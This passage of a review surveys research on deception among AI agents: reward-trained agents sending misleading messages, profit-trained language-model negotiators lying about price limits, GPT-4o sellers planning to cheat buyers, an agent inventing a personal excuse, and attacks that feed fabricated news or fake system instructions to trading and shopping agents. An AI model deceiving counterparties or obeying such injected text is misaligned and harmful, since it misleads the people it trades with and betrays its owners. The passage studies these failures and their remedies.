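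The teams had three tasks. In the first, six agents had to visit every free cell of a map, and each earned a reward for entering an unvisited cell. The second was the same, except that only cells in the right-hand half counted. In the third, sixteen agents had to reach their own goals without any two occupying the same cell. The table shows the average reward per agent.

| Task | Agent | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent communicating | After the team retrained |
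|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | Selfish | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | Teammates | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Half map | Selfish | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | Teammates | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | Selfish | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | Teammates | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The selfish agent earned 128%, 229% and 112% more reward when it could communicate. The last figure is the least certain because the silent agent's results varied widely from game to game.

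Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observations from its messages. The reconstructions matched what cooperative agents had seen, but for the selfish agent they gave a false picture of which cells it had covered. Its teammates' internal estimates of the covered area also became wrong. The messages therefore misled teammates even if the selfish agent had developed its own code, which the interpreter misread, because the teammates still read messages in the old code.

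The false messages helped the selfish agent only where the agents competed for something. When the researchers physically divided the map so that the selfish agent shared no cells with the others, communicating made no difference to any agent's reward. The selfish agent's reward did not take the others into account, but the agent was not designed to harm the team.

The training rule explains how it found such effective lies. In simplified form, the rule was:

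change in the selfish agent's settings ∝ its own gain × Σ (effect of those settings on the probability of each agent's action)

The sum covers every agent in the team, not only the selfish one. If a message made a teammate more likely to turn left, and the selfish agent then did better than expected, training made such messages more likely. Training could trace exactly how a change in the selfish agent's messages would alter its teammates' choices, an advantage that a real adversary would rarely have. Ward and Hexmoor's simulated deceivers did much less damage when they didn't know how their victims planned.

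Retraining let the teammates recover about 70% to 90% of what they had lost compared with the original, fully cooperative team. The selfish agent ended up worse off than if it had never communicated. This recovery is encouraging, but only one side learned at a time. Real opponents usually both keep learning, a case Blumenkamp and Prorok left to future work.

### Bargaining for profit

Unlike both kinds of agent, language models have already learned what words mean and trained on many examples of haggling. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models as buyers and sellers of cheap goods such as rice, soap and canned tuna: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each model bargained against a copy of itself.

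In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a short message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both earned nothing. The researchers drew the two reservation prices at random, with the buyer's always higher, so a deal was always possible and the agents only had to divide the surplus, the gap between those two prices. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's reservation price lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00.

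The experiment had four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew the range that limit came from. Each model played 320 trials, eight for each of ten goods in each condition.

GPT-5.2 then read each conversation alongside both sides' true limits and rated the agents' honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 1 meant misleading claims that were not technically false, 2 meant neither misleading the other side nor volunteering anything, and 3 or 4 meant being open about the limit. For credulity, 2 meant weighing the other side's claims critically and 4 meant trusting them even against the agent's own interest.

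When only one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model, and the uninformed side's credulity was between 2.25 and 2.69. In one example of low honesty, a Claude Opus 4.7 bread seller with a limit of $1.32 told the buyer that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer paid $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the surplus. A GPT-5.2 banana seller was unusually frank. It truthfully told the buyer that its minimum was $1.20 and still sold for $1.55, five cents below an even split.

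On average, though, the better-informed side, which was mostly misleading, did worse. The uninformed side took 58% to 70% of the surplus. Bargaining theory predicts the reverse, since an agent that knows exactly how far the other can go should be able to push it to that limit.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices and informed agents made concessions towards them. The figures fit this explanation. Sonnet's buyers took 52% of the surplus when both sides knew both price limits, and 70% when only the seller did. An agent that can work out a fair price may aim for it, while one that can't may ask for more than it expects to get. The researchers did not test this separately. They also write that credulous, uninformed agents made the damaging concessions, but their price figures contradict this.

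The researchers also define "seller-unaware" games as those in which the seller knows both limits, the opposite of what the name suggests. This is probably a slip, because the instructions they gave the agents, reproduced in the appendix, match the names and the tables. The error matters because if they had run the experiment as defined, the informed side would have taken the larger share, as theory predicts, and the result would not be surprising.

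### What training on profit changed

The five models were already misleading buyers and sellers before the experiment rewarded them, so none of this shows that reward caused the dishonesty. Comparing the models can't show this either, because each played against itself and its average share of the surplus had to be close to half, however honest it was.

The evidence about reward comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The model tried 16 negotiations for each scenario, and training made the behaviour in the more profitable ones more likely. The researchers trained a buyer against an unchanged seller, a seller against an unchanged buyer, and a single model that played both sides against itself. They ran each setup with two versions of the training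 rule, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit the size of each update. The table compares the trained agents with the original model. Its first two rows show results for the condition used in training, and the third shows results for the condition in which neither side knew the other's limit.

| Trained side | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in honesty rating |
|---|---|---|
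| Buyer | −0.45 and −0.46 | −0.35 and −0.36 |
| Seller | +0.35 and +0.47 | −0.44 and −0.72 |
| Both | +0.15 and +0.23 | Seller −0.24 and −0.43; buyer +0.02 and −0.12 |

In each cell the first number is for GRPO and the second for CISPO. Training moved prices in favour of the side it rewarded, and that side's honesty rating fell. The effect was largest for the CISPO seller, which on average sold above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading.

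Total welfare fell too, because the trained sellers drove away more buyers. The GRPO seller's deal rate was 13 percentage points lower than the original model's, and the CISPO seller's was 28 points lower. When both sides were trained, they settled on prices that favoured the seller rather than on an even split. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, the pair together captured 83% of the surplus, down from 90%. The size of the largest loss is unclear. The researchers report in the main text that training both sides reduced welfare by up to 0.14, but in the appendix they attribute that figure to the jointly trained model playing only the seller, and give 0.08 for the model playing both sides.

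Credulity changed less consistently. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers became slightly more credulous, by about 0.11 when trained alone and 0.15 when trained together with the seller. Sellers trained alone became less credulous. Training for profit therefore didn't make agents warier in general, even though wariness should have helped protect the buyers.

These ratings need some caution because they evidently reflect the conversation as well as the agent. The same untrained buyer scored 0.46 higher on credulity when it faced the GRPO seller. Untrained sellers' honesty scores also moved by about 0.1 in some conditions, so changes of that size probably mean little, but the drops for trained agents are several times larger. The size of the drop depends on details of the training. The CISPO buyer lost half as much honesty when the researchers stopped ranking the 16 negotiations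 and used their profits directly.

Another weakness is that the judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five contestants, and a model may be lenient towards its own way of bargaining. Its average honesty score, about 1.36, was among the highest, but GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B scored nearly the same. This problem matters less for the comparison before and after training, since both versions were Qwen models.

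What the judge counted as dishonest is less clear. In one example, the original model and the version trained on both sides sold salt with almost the same bland remarks about a fair price that would suit everyone, but their prices differed. The trained seller asked for $7.00 when the buyer's limit was $6.17, and they traded at $6.50. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that training changed the offers more than the language. Some of the measured fall in honesty may therefore be hard bargaining in polite language, which hurts the buyer but isn't the same as inventing a cost.

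### Vagueness and misleading truths

Outright lies seem uncommon even when a language model's role calls for deception. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, with Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, playing every part. Most players are crewmates, who do chores around a spaceship. One or more are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body, everyone alive discusses it and votes on whom to eject. The impostors win if there are as many of them as crewmates.

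The researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify what players said in these meetings. Of the statements it labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads but is technically true. Another 2.2% were false statements, 0.7% concealed something relevant, and the rest were unclassifiable. Neither the mix of these types nor the amount of each was statistically significantly related to winning.

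Milkowski and Weninger attribute the vagueness to the model's earlier training, which penalises false statements more than evasive ones. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and did not vary its training. Equivocation was also the most common category among crewmates, who had no murders to hide, so some of it was probably Llama's default style. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion, but longer games have more meetings and would produce more of both anyway.

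True statements can do harm when they are chosen to mislead. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, built a system that inferred another agent's goals and then wrote messages to steer it into acting against them. In a text role-playing game, 88.5% of the system's successful deceptions used true statements with misleading framing. Because the system was designed to deceive, the result doesn't show what an agent would learn from reward alone. It does show that an agent can mislead effectively while passing a fact check, and training that punished only false statements would not penalize this kind of deception.

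### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at the same time, and no promise is binding. Players need allies to make much progress, but each is trying to win alone, so most alliances end in betrayal.

In 2022 the technology company Meta introduced Cicero, an agent that negotiated with people in ordinary English. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report, it played 40 games in an anonymous online league, averaged more than twice its opponents' score and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Its designers did not leave honesty to the reward. They separated choosing moves from writing messages and connected the two as follows:

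1. A planning program predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chose Cicero's own move.
2. A language model wrote a message that reflected the move Cicero really intended to make.
3. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, that contradicted the plan or that were likely to cost Cicero points.

People's messages in the training games didn't always match their moves. To teach the language model to match words to plans, the researchers selected cases in which an automatic lie detector classified a player as truthful, and used them to train another model to predict moves from conversation. This model then labelled every message with the plan it implied, and the language model learned from those labels rather than from what the players went on to do.

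This design made Cicero more honest, but it could still mislead other players. Telling an opponent the real plan can give away an attack, so one filter estimated how others would react to each message and withheld the damaging ones. Cicero could keep quiet about an attack and let its victim go on feeling safe. It also revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise that matched the plan when Cicero made it could be out of date by the end of the turn. The filter for contradictions caught only 65% of them in a test. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the agent as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, but acknowledge that some of its messages contradicted its plans.

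Honesty may have helped Cicero win. According to Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, early versions were more deceptive and played badly, and results improved after the team added filters against lying. Diplomacy players can stop cooperating with someone they distrust, but the buyers in the bargaining study would never meet the same seller again.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, examined Cicero's honesty more closely in 24 games between copies of Cicero and paid human players, who knew that some of their opponents were machines. The players recorded their intended moves before each round of talks and marked the messages they thought were lies, including their own. The researchers also built a program that compared promised moves with actual ones. It flagged a broken promise in 0.76% of Cicero's messages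 to humans, 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero and 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. Only 51% of the flags were correct, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates, though the ranking still assumes that the program makes similar errors for everyone.

The players did not notice that Cicero, which was built to be honest, was keeping its word more often. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Some of the suspicion may have come from knowing that machines were playing, and some from Cicero's contradictions, which a reader could easily mistake for lies. The players were poor judges of lies in any case. People marked 45 of their own messages to each other as lies, and the recipients recognised five of them. People also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of those to other humans.

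Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, but probably not because of what it told people. When it suggested a move that a human player hadn't planned, the player adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the suggestion came from another human. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero with different abilities to communicate. The best form of communication was worth about 0.2 extra supply centres, the territories that count towards winning, while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8. These results weaken the claim that honesty won Cicero its games, though they are consistent with the idea that a strong player can win while being mostly honest.

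### Designing a reward that keeps the sender honest

Training that rewards only the outcome is most likely to make an agent less honest when the agent competes with the receiver, and the receiver acts on the agent's messages but can neither adapt nor refuse to deal with it again. The selfish agent on the grid and the profit-trained negotiators both faced such receivers. The prosocial negotiators shared a reward and learned to send informative messages. Selfish agents that started without a common language did not learn to send meaningful messages, whether honest or deceptive.

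The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each lie. In the example with the seller whose limit was 60, the lie earned 10 more than the truth. If a checker catches half of all lies, the penalty has to exceed 20 for honesty to earn more on average. But the checker also has to be accurate. If its accusations were right only as often as those of the Diplomacy detector, it would impose about half of its penalties on agents that had kept their word. A checker that looked only for false statements would encourage the agent to mislead with vague or selectively true ones.

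Cicero's designers avoided part of this problem by making the language model write from the agent's real plan, so that the reward for winning did not directly shape what it said. That approach suits messages about what the agent is going to do. A seller's claim about its costs doesn't describe a planned move, so the designer would have to tie the claim to the agent's actual records. In either case, the designer needs to measure honesty separately after training, because profit figures alone can't show whether an agent earns more because it negotiates better or because it has learned to mislead.

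## False orders and false news in automated trading

A trading program gets its information about a market partly from other traders' orders and partly from the news. Strangers can easily falsify both, and the program may have less than a second to decide whether to act.

### How an order book works

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. These are limit orders, which state a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. A small book might look like this:

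| Price | Units buyers want | Units sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | | 6 |
| 102 | | 4 |
| 101 | | 2 |
| 99 | 2 | |
| 98 | 4 | |
| 97 | 6 | |

The best bid is the highest price a buyer offers, here 99. The best ask is the lowest price a seller asks, here 101, and anyone who wants to buy immediately pays it. The other orders wait until someone accepts them or their owners cancel them.

Waiting orders carry information because traders act on what they know, so many programs compare the two sides of the book. *Endogenous Formation of Limit Order Books* (2016) measures the imbalance as the units at the best bid divided by the units at the best ask, minus one. Applied to this whole book, which has 12 units on each side, the formula gives 12/12 − 1 = 0.

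Now suppose a trader who doesn't want to buy adds a buy order for 200 units at 98. The imbalance across the whole book jumps to 212/12 − 1 = 16.7, which looks like a surge in demand. The order will probably never trade, because sellers will deal with the buyers at 99 first and the trader can cancel before they reach 98. If other traders raise their bids in response, the trader can sell units it already owns at a better price. This is order spoofing, which US law has banned since 2010. A program that measured the imbalance only at the best prices would still get 0, so a program's exposure to spoofing depends on which part of the book it reads.

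Spoofing can happen without a person planning it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) report in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that learning algorithms can come to manipulate the order book unintentionally, and that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange favour this.

### Simulated traders that learn from the book

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) simulated markets in which 28 or 65 traders bought and sold a single security. The security's underlying value moved randomly but tended to return to 100,000. Each trader received an imprecise reading of that value whenever it came to the market. Traders also had private reasons to want more or less of the security.

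The traders could choose between two approaches. "Zero intelligence" traders set their prices from their own information and didn't try to learn from other people's orders, so false orders could not change what they believed. "Heuristic belief learning" traders used the record of recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at each price would trade. A buyer of this kind estimated:

chance that a bid at price P trades = S / (S + F)

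S is the number of past bids at P or lower that traded, plus the number of all offers to sell at P or lower. F is the number of bids at P or higher that failed, including those left waiting too long. The trader then chose the price with the highest expected gain, which is the amount by which its valuation exceeds the price, multiplied by the chance of trading.

Suppose the security is worth 105 to a buyer choosing between bids of 98 and 100. At 98, S is 6 and F is 4, so the chance of a trade is 60% and the expected gain is 7 × 0.6 = 4.2. At 100, the chance is 80% and the expected gain is 5 × 0.8 = 4.0, so the buyer bids 98. If a spoofer's 200 units then wait at 98 without trading, F rises to 204 and the chance at 98 falls to 3%. The estimate for 100 doesn't change, because the false bid was below 100. The buyer now bids 100, which becomes the best bid, and the spoofer can move its false order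 up to 99.

Wang and colleagues created nine market conditions, varying how much the underlying value moved and how noisy the traders' own readings of it were. They searched each condition for equilibria in the traders' choice of strategy. They measured welfare as the ordinary traders' total gains from trade, or surplus.

Without a spoofer, some traders learned from the order book in most conditions, and the market usually benefited. In a calm market with 28 well-informed traders, between 88% and 98% of them learned, and together the traders captured about 99% of the possible gains, compared with 92% when they could not learn. Prices also followed the underlying value more closely when traders learned. But with 65 traders whose own readings were very noisy, markets without learning sometimes did slightly better.

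The researchers then added a spoofer that kept a false buy order for 200 units just below the best bid. The average order book held 12 units on each side in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. Prices rose in every condition where traders learned from the book, and rose more in the smaller market. The rise tended to grow when most traders were learners, because their higher bids reinforced each other's false beliefs, but it faded when most traders ignored the book.

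The learners' total surplus fell by an average of 184 in the smaller market and 238 in the larger one. Traders who ignored the order book gained 19 and 40, because they could trade with the misled learners. The net loss was less than 1% of all gains from trade, but it was large compared with what false orders added to a spoofer's profit. In the smaller market, a spoofer that bought one unit, pushed up the price and sold made 206.1, against 201.8 for the same trades without false orders. It would presumably have earned more by holding more units. A spoofer's profit is a poor guide to the harm it does, because the false price affects everyone's trades.

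When traders could change strategy in response to the spoofer, fewer learned from the order book, but in most conditions some still did. In the calm market with 28 traders, the share of learners fell to 78%, and the group still captured 98% of the possible gains, compared with 92% without learning. Surplus fell more where the learners disappeared. In one of the volatile markets with 65 traders, about a third had learned from the book before the spoofer arrived but none did afterwards, and surplus fell by about 5%.

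In later simulations, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and less harmful to others, when liquidity was high, that is, when traders could easily buy and sell without moving the price.

### Hiding or ignoring part of the book

Catching spoofers is hard because honest traders also cancel orders constantly. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, with a median order lifetime of less than a second. They therefore looked for ways to make spoofing less profitable without detecting it.

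An exchange could hide the best few prices on each side of the order book while still publishing every completed trade. A spoofer would then have to place its visible false orders further from the best bid, where they have less influence. It also couldn't see how many genuine buy orders would be filled before its own, so it would be harder for it to judge the risk of an unwanted purchase.

The researchers tested this with 64 ordinary traders and one that could choose whether to spoof. The table shows the midpoint of each published 95% range for the ordinary traders' surplus. Each range extends about 100 to 175 above and below it. Where a cell gives two numbers, the search found several stable outcomes.

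| Prices hidden on each side | Calm market, noisy private information | Medium on both | Volatile market, precise private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, spoofing not allowed | 42,225 | 42,089 | 41,700–41,869 |
| None | 41,793 | 41,753–41,777 | 41,710 |
| One | 41,948 | 41,890–42,033 | 41,192–41,593 |
| Two | 41,894 | 41,823 | 41,211 |
| Four | 41,664–41,672 | 38,917–41,769 | 39,680 |

The manipulator always chose to spoof when the full order book was visible. In the calm market, hiding one price stopped the spoofing and recovered about a third of the loss, though that gain is close to the margin of error. Hiding one price also helped in the medium market, where spoofing stopped in three of the four outcomes. It made things worse in the volatile market, where spoofing had cost traders little and they needed recent orders to keep up with a moving value. Hiding four prices drove all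 learners out of that market and reduced surplus by nearly 5%.

A spoofer might try to find the hidden prices by submitting small test orders. In the simulations, this took several attempts at every step and sometimes led to unwanted purchases, and the effort and risk generally outweighed the gain.

Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring some orders. Wang and colleagues found that learners relied most on the best bid and ask and lost little by ignoring orders at the second- or third-best price. False orders worked best just behind the best bid, so a trader could ignore orders there without losing much useful information. In the calm market, learners that remembered the last five trades earned 42,096 without a spoofer and 41,687 with one. In one outcome where they all ignored the second-best price, they earned 42,116 despite the spoofer.

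The traders in that test could adapt, but the spoofer kept to one tactic. A real spoofer would look for prices at which traders still took orders into account. But moving its orders further below the best bid made them less effective in other runs, and moving them up to the best bid would risk buying units it didn't want.

### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that there had been two explosions in the White House and that President Obama was injured. KQED gives the time of the post as 1:07 p.m. in New York. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Almost every US market dropped within three minutes, and the S&P 500 companies lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data carried by Daily Maverick.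 The agency denied the report at 1:12 p.m., according to The Washington Times (2013). Prices recovered about as quickly as they had fallen, and the S&P 500 ended the day 1.04% higher.

The $136.5 billion was a brief drop in market value, not money that investors lost. People who held their shares throughout were unaffected, while those who sold during the dip lost money to those who bought. Some traders blamed automated trading for the speed of the fall, but the news reports don't show how much of the selling came from programs.

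Checking another channel would have exposed the false message, since DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reported that the claim never appeared on AP's own news wire. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the message came from the agency's genuine account. A program that waited for the wire would have avoided the false alarm, but it would also have reacted later to every genuine story that appeared on Twitter first.

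### Language-model traders and fabricated news

Some US brokers now let customers connect language-model agents to their accounts, which can read almost any text and trade on it. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested how far fabricated posts could control such an agent. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, and made each decision in a single step from price data and a news feed covering 15 US stocks. The hypothetical attacker could only post text in public. An attack succeeded if the agent's decision differed from the one it made without the false item. When the researchers repeated 150 decisions without any false item, none changed.

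Fabricated market information changed 62% of the agent's decisions, compared with 14% for text containing new instructions. The agent mostly ignored instructions that conflicted with its trading policy, but the policy required it to act on news. Two short reports of serious misconduct by a company's executives changed every decision on all 15 stocks.

The agent seemed to judge a report by how it was written. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the signs of urgency from one of these reports, the report's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although its claim was the same. This result comes from only five runs with a single stock. The agent did check which company a report was about, as false reports about one company changed its decisions about another only 7% of the time.

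Using a stronger model was a partial defence. GPT-4o resisted fake technical indicators and fake agreement between sources, which its own market data could contradict, but the misconduct reports still changed 93% of its decisions. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, changed its decision in 45% of its tests, about the same overall rate as GPT-4o. These comparisons used only five stocks and five attacks, and the researchers chose those attacks because they had worked well on the smaller model.

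Using several agents to make the decision helped in some arrangements but not in others. On a set of eight stocks, the single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs. The rate fell to 9% when three analysts reported to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader, but it was 74% when three analysts debated and the trader read the whole exchange. Wang and Saxena suggest that the aggregator compared the claim with the other evidence and gave the trader a hedged account, whereas the debate made the analysts appear to agree on the false story. All three analysts in each team read the same feed, so their agreement did not independently confirm the story.

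The false stories changed the agent's decisions more consistently than its returns, because the attacker chose which way the agent traded but the profit or loss depended on the market. In a two-month replay of real prices, the agent had $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money, and a positive false story led it to buy about $16,000 of stock. Daily positive stories earned it an average of $1,309 more than it made without them, because most of the stocks happened to rise, but they also increased its largest temporary loss. Daily negative stories cost it an average of $309. Wang and Saxena also cite an experiment by Rizvani and colleagues, in which invisible changes to one day of headlines lowered a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

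Small changes to genuine news can also mislead trading agents. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a program that altered details such as figures, causes and dates in Bitcoin news, and used feedback from the trading agent to learn which changes worked. False items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, and 26.67% of its decisions changed. The attack also altered the agent's standing instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, so the 26.67% overstates the effect of false news alone. The agent was more robust when it was given structured evidence from past prices that it could compare with the news.

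Price data isn't a perfect check, because an attacker may falsify it too. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) showed that small changes to the data stream could control a trading program's actions, though the programs it tested predate language-model agents.

### When an agent should ignore an input

Every input that improves a forecast also gives someone a way to distort it. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on the same agent. The agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks in a replay of real prices from one October, without trading fees.

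| News the agent received | Return | Annualised volatility | Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81% | 13.70% | 5.72 |
| Genuine | 11.59% | 30.19% | 4.34 |
| Fabricated | 5.26% | 18.49% | 3.20 |

An agent can weigh a whole feed in the same way as a single doubtful message. If the feed adds g when genuine and costs l when falsified, using it raises the expected return as long as p, the chance of falsification, is low enough:

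p < g / (g + l)

Here g is 3.78 percentage points and l is 2.55, so the agent should read the news unless the chance of a falsified feed is above about 60%. That threshold is high because even a badly misled agent made money in a month when the market rose. A single month is too little data to establish the real figures. The last column also supports a different conclusion. Genuine news more than doubled the agent's volatility and lowered its return relative to risk, so an owner who cares about risk might have preferred an agent that read no news.

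The formula treats p as fixed, but an attacker has more reason to falsify an input when more agents rely on it. Spoofing moved prices in the simulations only because some traders learned from the order book. An agent therefore can't estimate p from a period when nobody had reason to attack. A feed's good record is also weaker evidence that it's reliable once many agents trade on it.

The evidence favours ignoring an input when the agent would lose little without it, as with orders at the second-best price. It also favours ignoring the order book when the agent has good information of its own and values change too quickly for past orders to help much. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of those conditions with 28 traders, no trader learned from the order book even without a spoofer. When traders' own information was poor, most kept learning from it despite the spoofer.

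News is harder to filter out because a false report of an arrest can be worded exactly like a true one, so a filter based only on the text will block both or neither. An agent can instead limit how much any unconfirmed report affects its trades. Yan and colleagues tested a second agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps and kept only 27% of its money invested on average. It earned 5.83% on fabricated news, and its largest temporary loss was 0.99%, compared with 4.92% for the more flexible agent. Wang and Saxena propose a cap on how much one unconfirmed report can change a position, but they didn't test it. A 10% cap would have limited their agent's forced purchase to $2,000 instead of about $16,000, but the agent would also have bought only $2,000 of stock on a true story until it found confirmation.

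## Buying and selling agents: making honest claims pay

An agent that buys second-hand goods or hires a contractor often has only the seller's description to rely on, whereas one that trades shares can at least compare a news report with market prices. Language-model agents have begun to trade with each other in markets where buyers depend on such descriptions, mostly in experiments, and researchers have tested several ways to make honest descriptions more profitable than false ones.

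### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, set up a week-long market in which agents traded its employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

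Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which the deals did not count. In two of the four versions, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying; the median price was $12. One owner's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

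People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Anthropic showed participants their results from all four versions before revealing how the versions differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. The fairness scores are weak evidence if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, because Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales would cancel out in the average. The rankings are better evidence, but 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference.

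The better terms did not depend on lying, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially adversarial. Some agents still made things up. One explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home, which Anthropic attributes to Claude playing the part of a person online. A different agent, looking for a bike, revealed in its first message that it could spend up to $100. The seller asked for $75 and they settled on $65, but a seller trained for profit, like those in the bargaining experiments described earlier, would probably have used that information to get a higher price.

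### False claims aimed at shopping agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market at Microsoft to see what happens when sellers lie. Customers' agents searched for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. An order was worth twice its average price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. A customer who needed parking and paid the average price of $20 for a meal therefore gained $20 if the restaurant really had parking, and lost $20 if it did not.

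The researchers added false claims to a business's description, including invented awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at nearby rivals, and fake system instructions to choose the business. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, typically giving the dishonest business less than one of three possible payments, though Gemini gave a restaurant 1.6 on average when the fake instructions claimed an emergency. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often gave every payment to the business that used fake instructions. Invented awards and reviews also worked well on the two small models.

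By contrast, the share-trading agent in the previous section resisted fake instructions better than fake facts, because its policy required it to act on news. A shopping agent has no similar rule requiring it to act on restaurant awards.

An agent can resist false claims and still be a careless buyer. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 compared offers more than the other models did, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. Customers' total gains also fell when the search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may do better, but where buyers favour the first proposal this strongly,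 a business gains more by answering quickly than by offering something better and describing it honestly.

### Reputation scores

The most familiar way to reward honesty is to publish buyers' ratings. A seller that cheats makes a quick profit but loses later sales, so honesty is more profitable if the seller expects enough future business and keeps the same name.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o playing every buyer and seller. Sellers chose the real quality of their goods and the quality they advertised, while the platform fixed the prices. A seller who advertised honestly earned $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller who advertised a low-quality item as high quality earned $6, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers learned the real quality after paying and gave a thumbs up or down, which became public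 after a delay.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers questioned them about their plans. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. About 63% planned to come back under a new identity, and 43% planned to exploit the opening rounds, before any ratings appeared. The questions may have suggested some of these plans to the sellers, but they did cheat. On average, 46 of the 357 sales in each run involved misdescribed goods. Human sellers use the same tactics. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site.

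### Warrants

A warrant attaches a penalty to a single claim, so it can deter a seller with no future sales to protect. In Lei and colleagues' version, a seller could deposit $8 with the platform when it advertised an item as high quality. A buyer who received something worse could challenge the claim for $1. If the platform found the claim false, the buyer got the $8 and the seller ended up losing $2 on the sale.

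Adding warrants to the ratings cut misdescribed sales from 46 to 14 per run. Buyers' total gain rose from 776 to 1,485. Sellers' profit rose too, from 1,234 to 1,625, because buyers bought more goods, and more of those goods were high quality.

The researchers then sent sellers messages about financial trouble. With ratings alone, sellers made between 7.4 and 9.8 deceptive sales per run, depending on the kind of trouble. Adding warrants reduced this to zero when the messages described higher platform fees and to 1.0 when they described a debt crisis. When the messages described a price war, warrants reduced deceptive sales only from 9.8 to 8.0. Buyers and sellers gained more overall with warrants, even in the price war.

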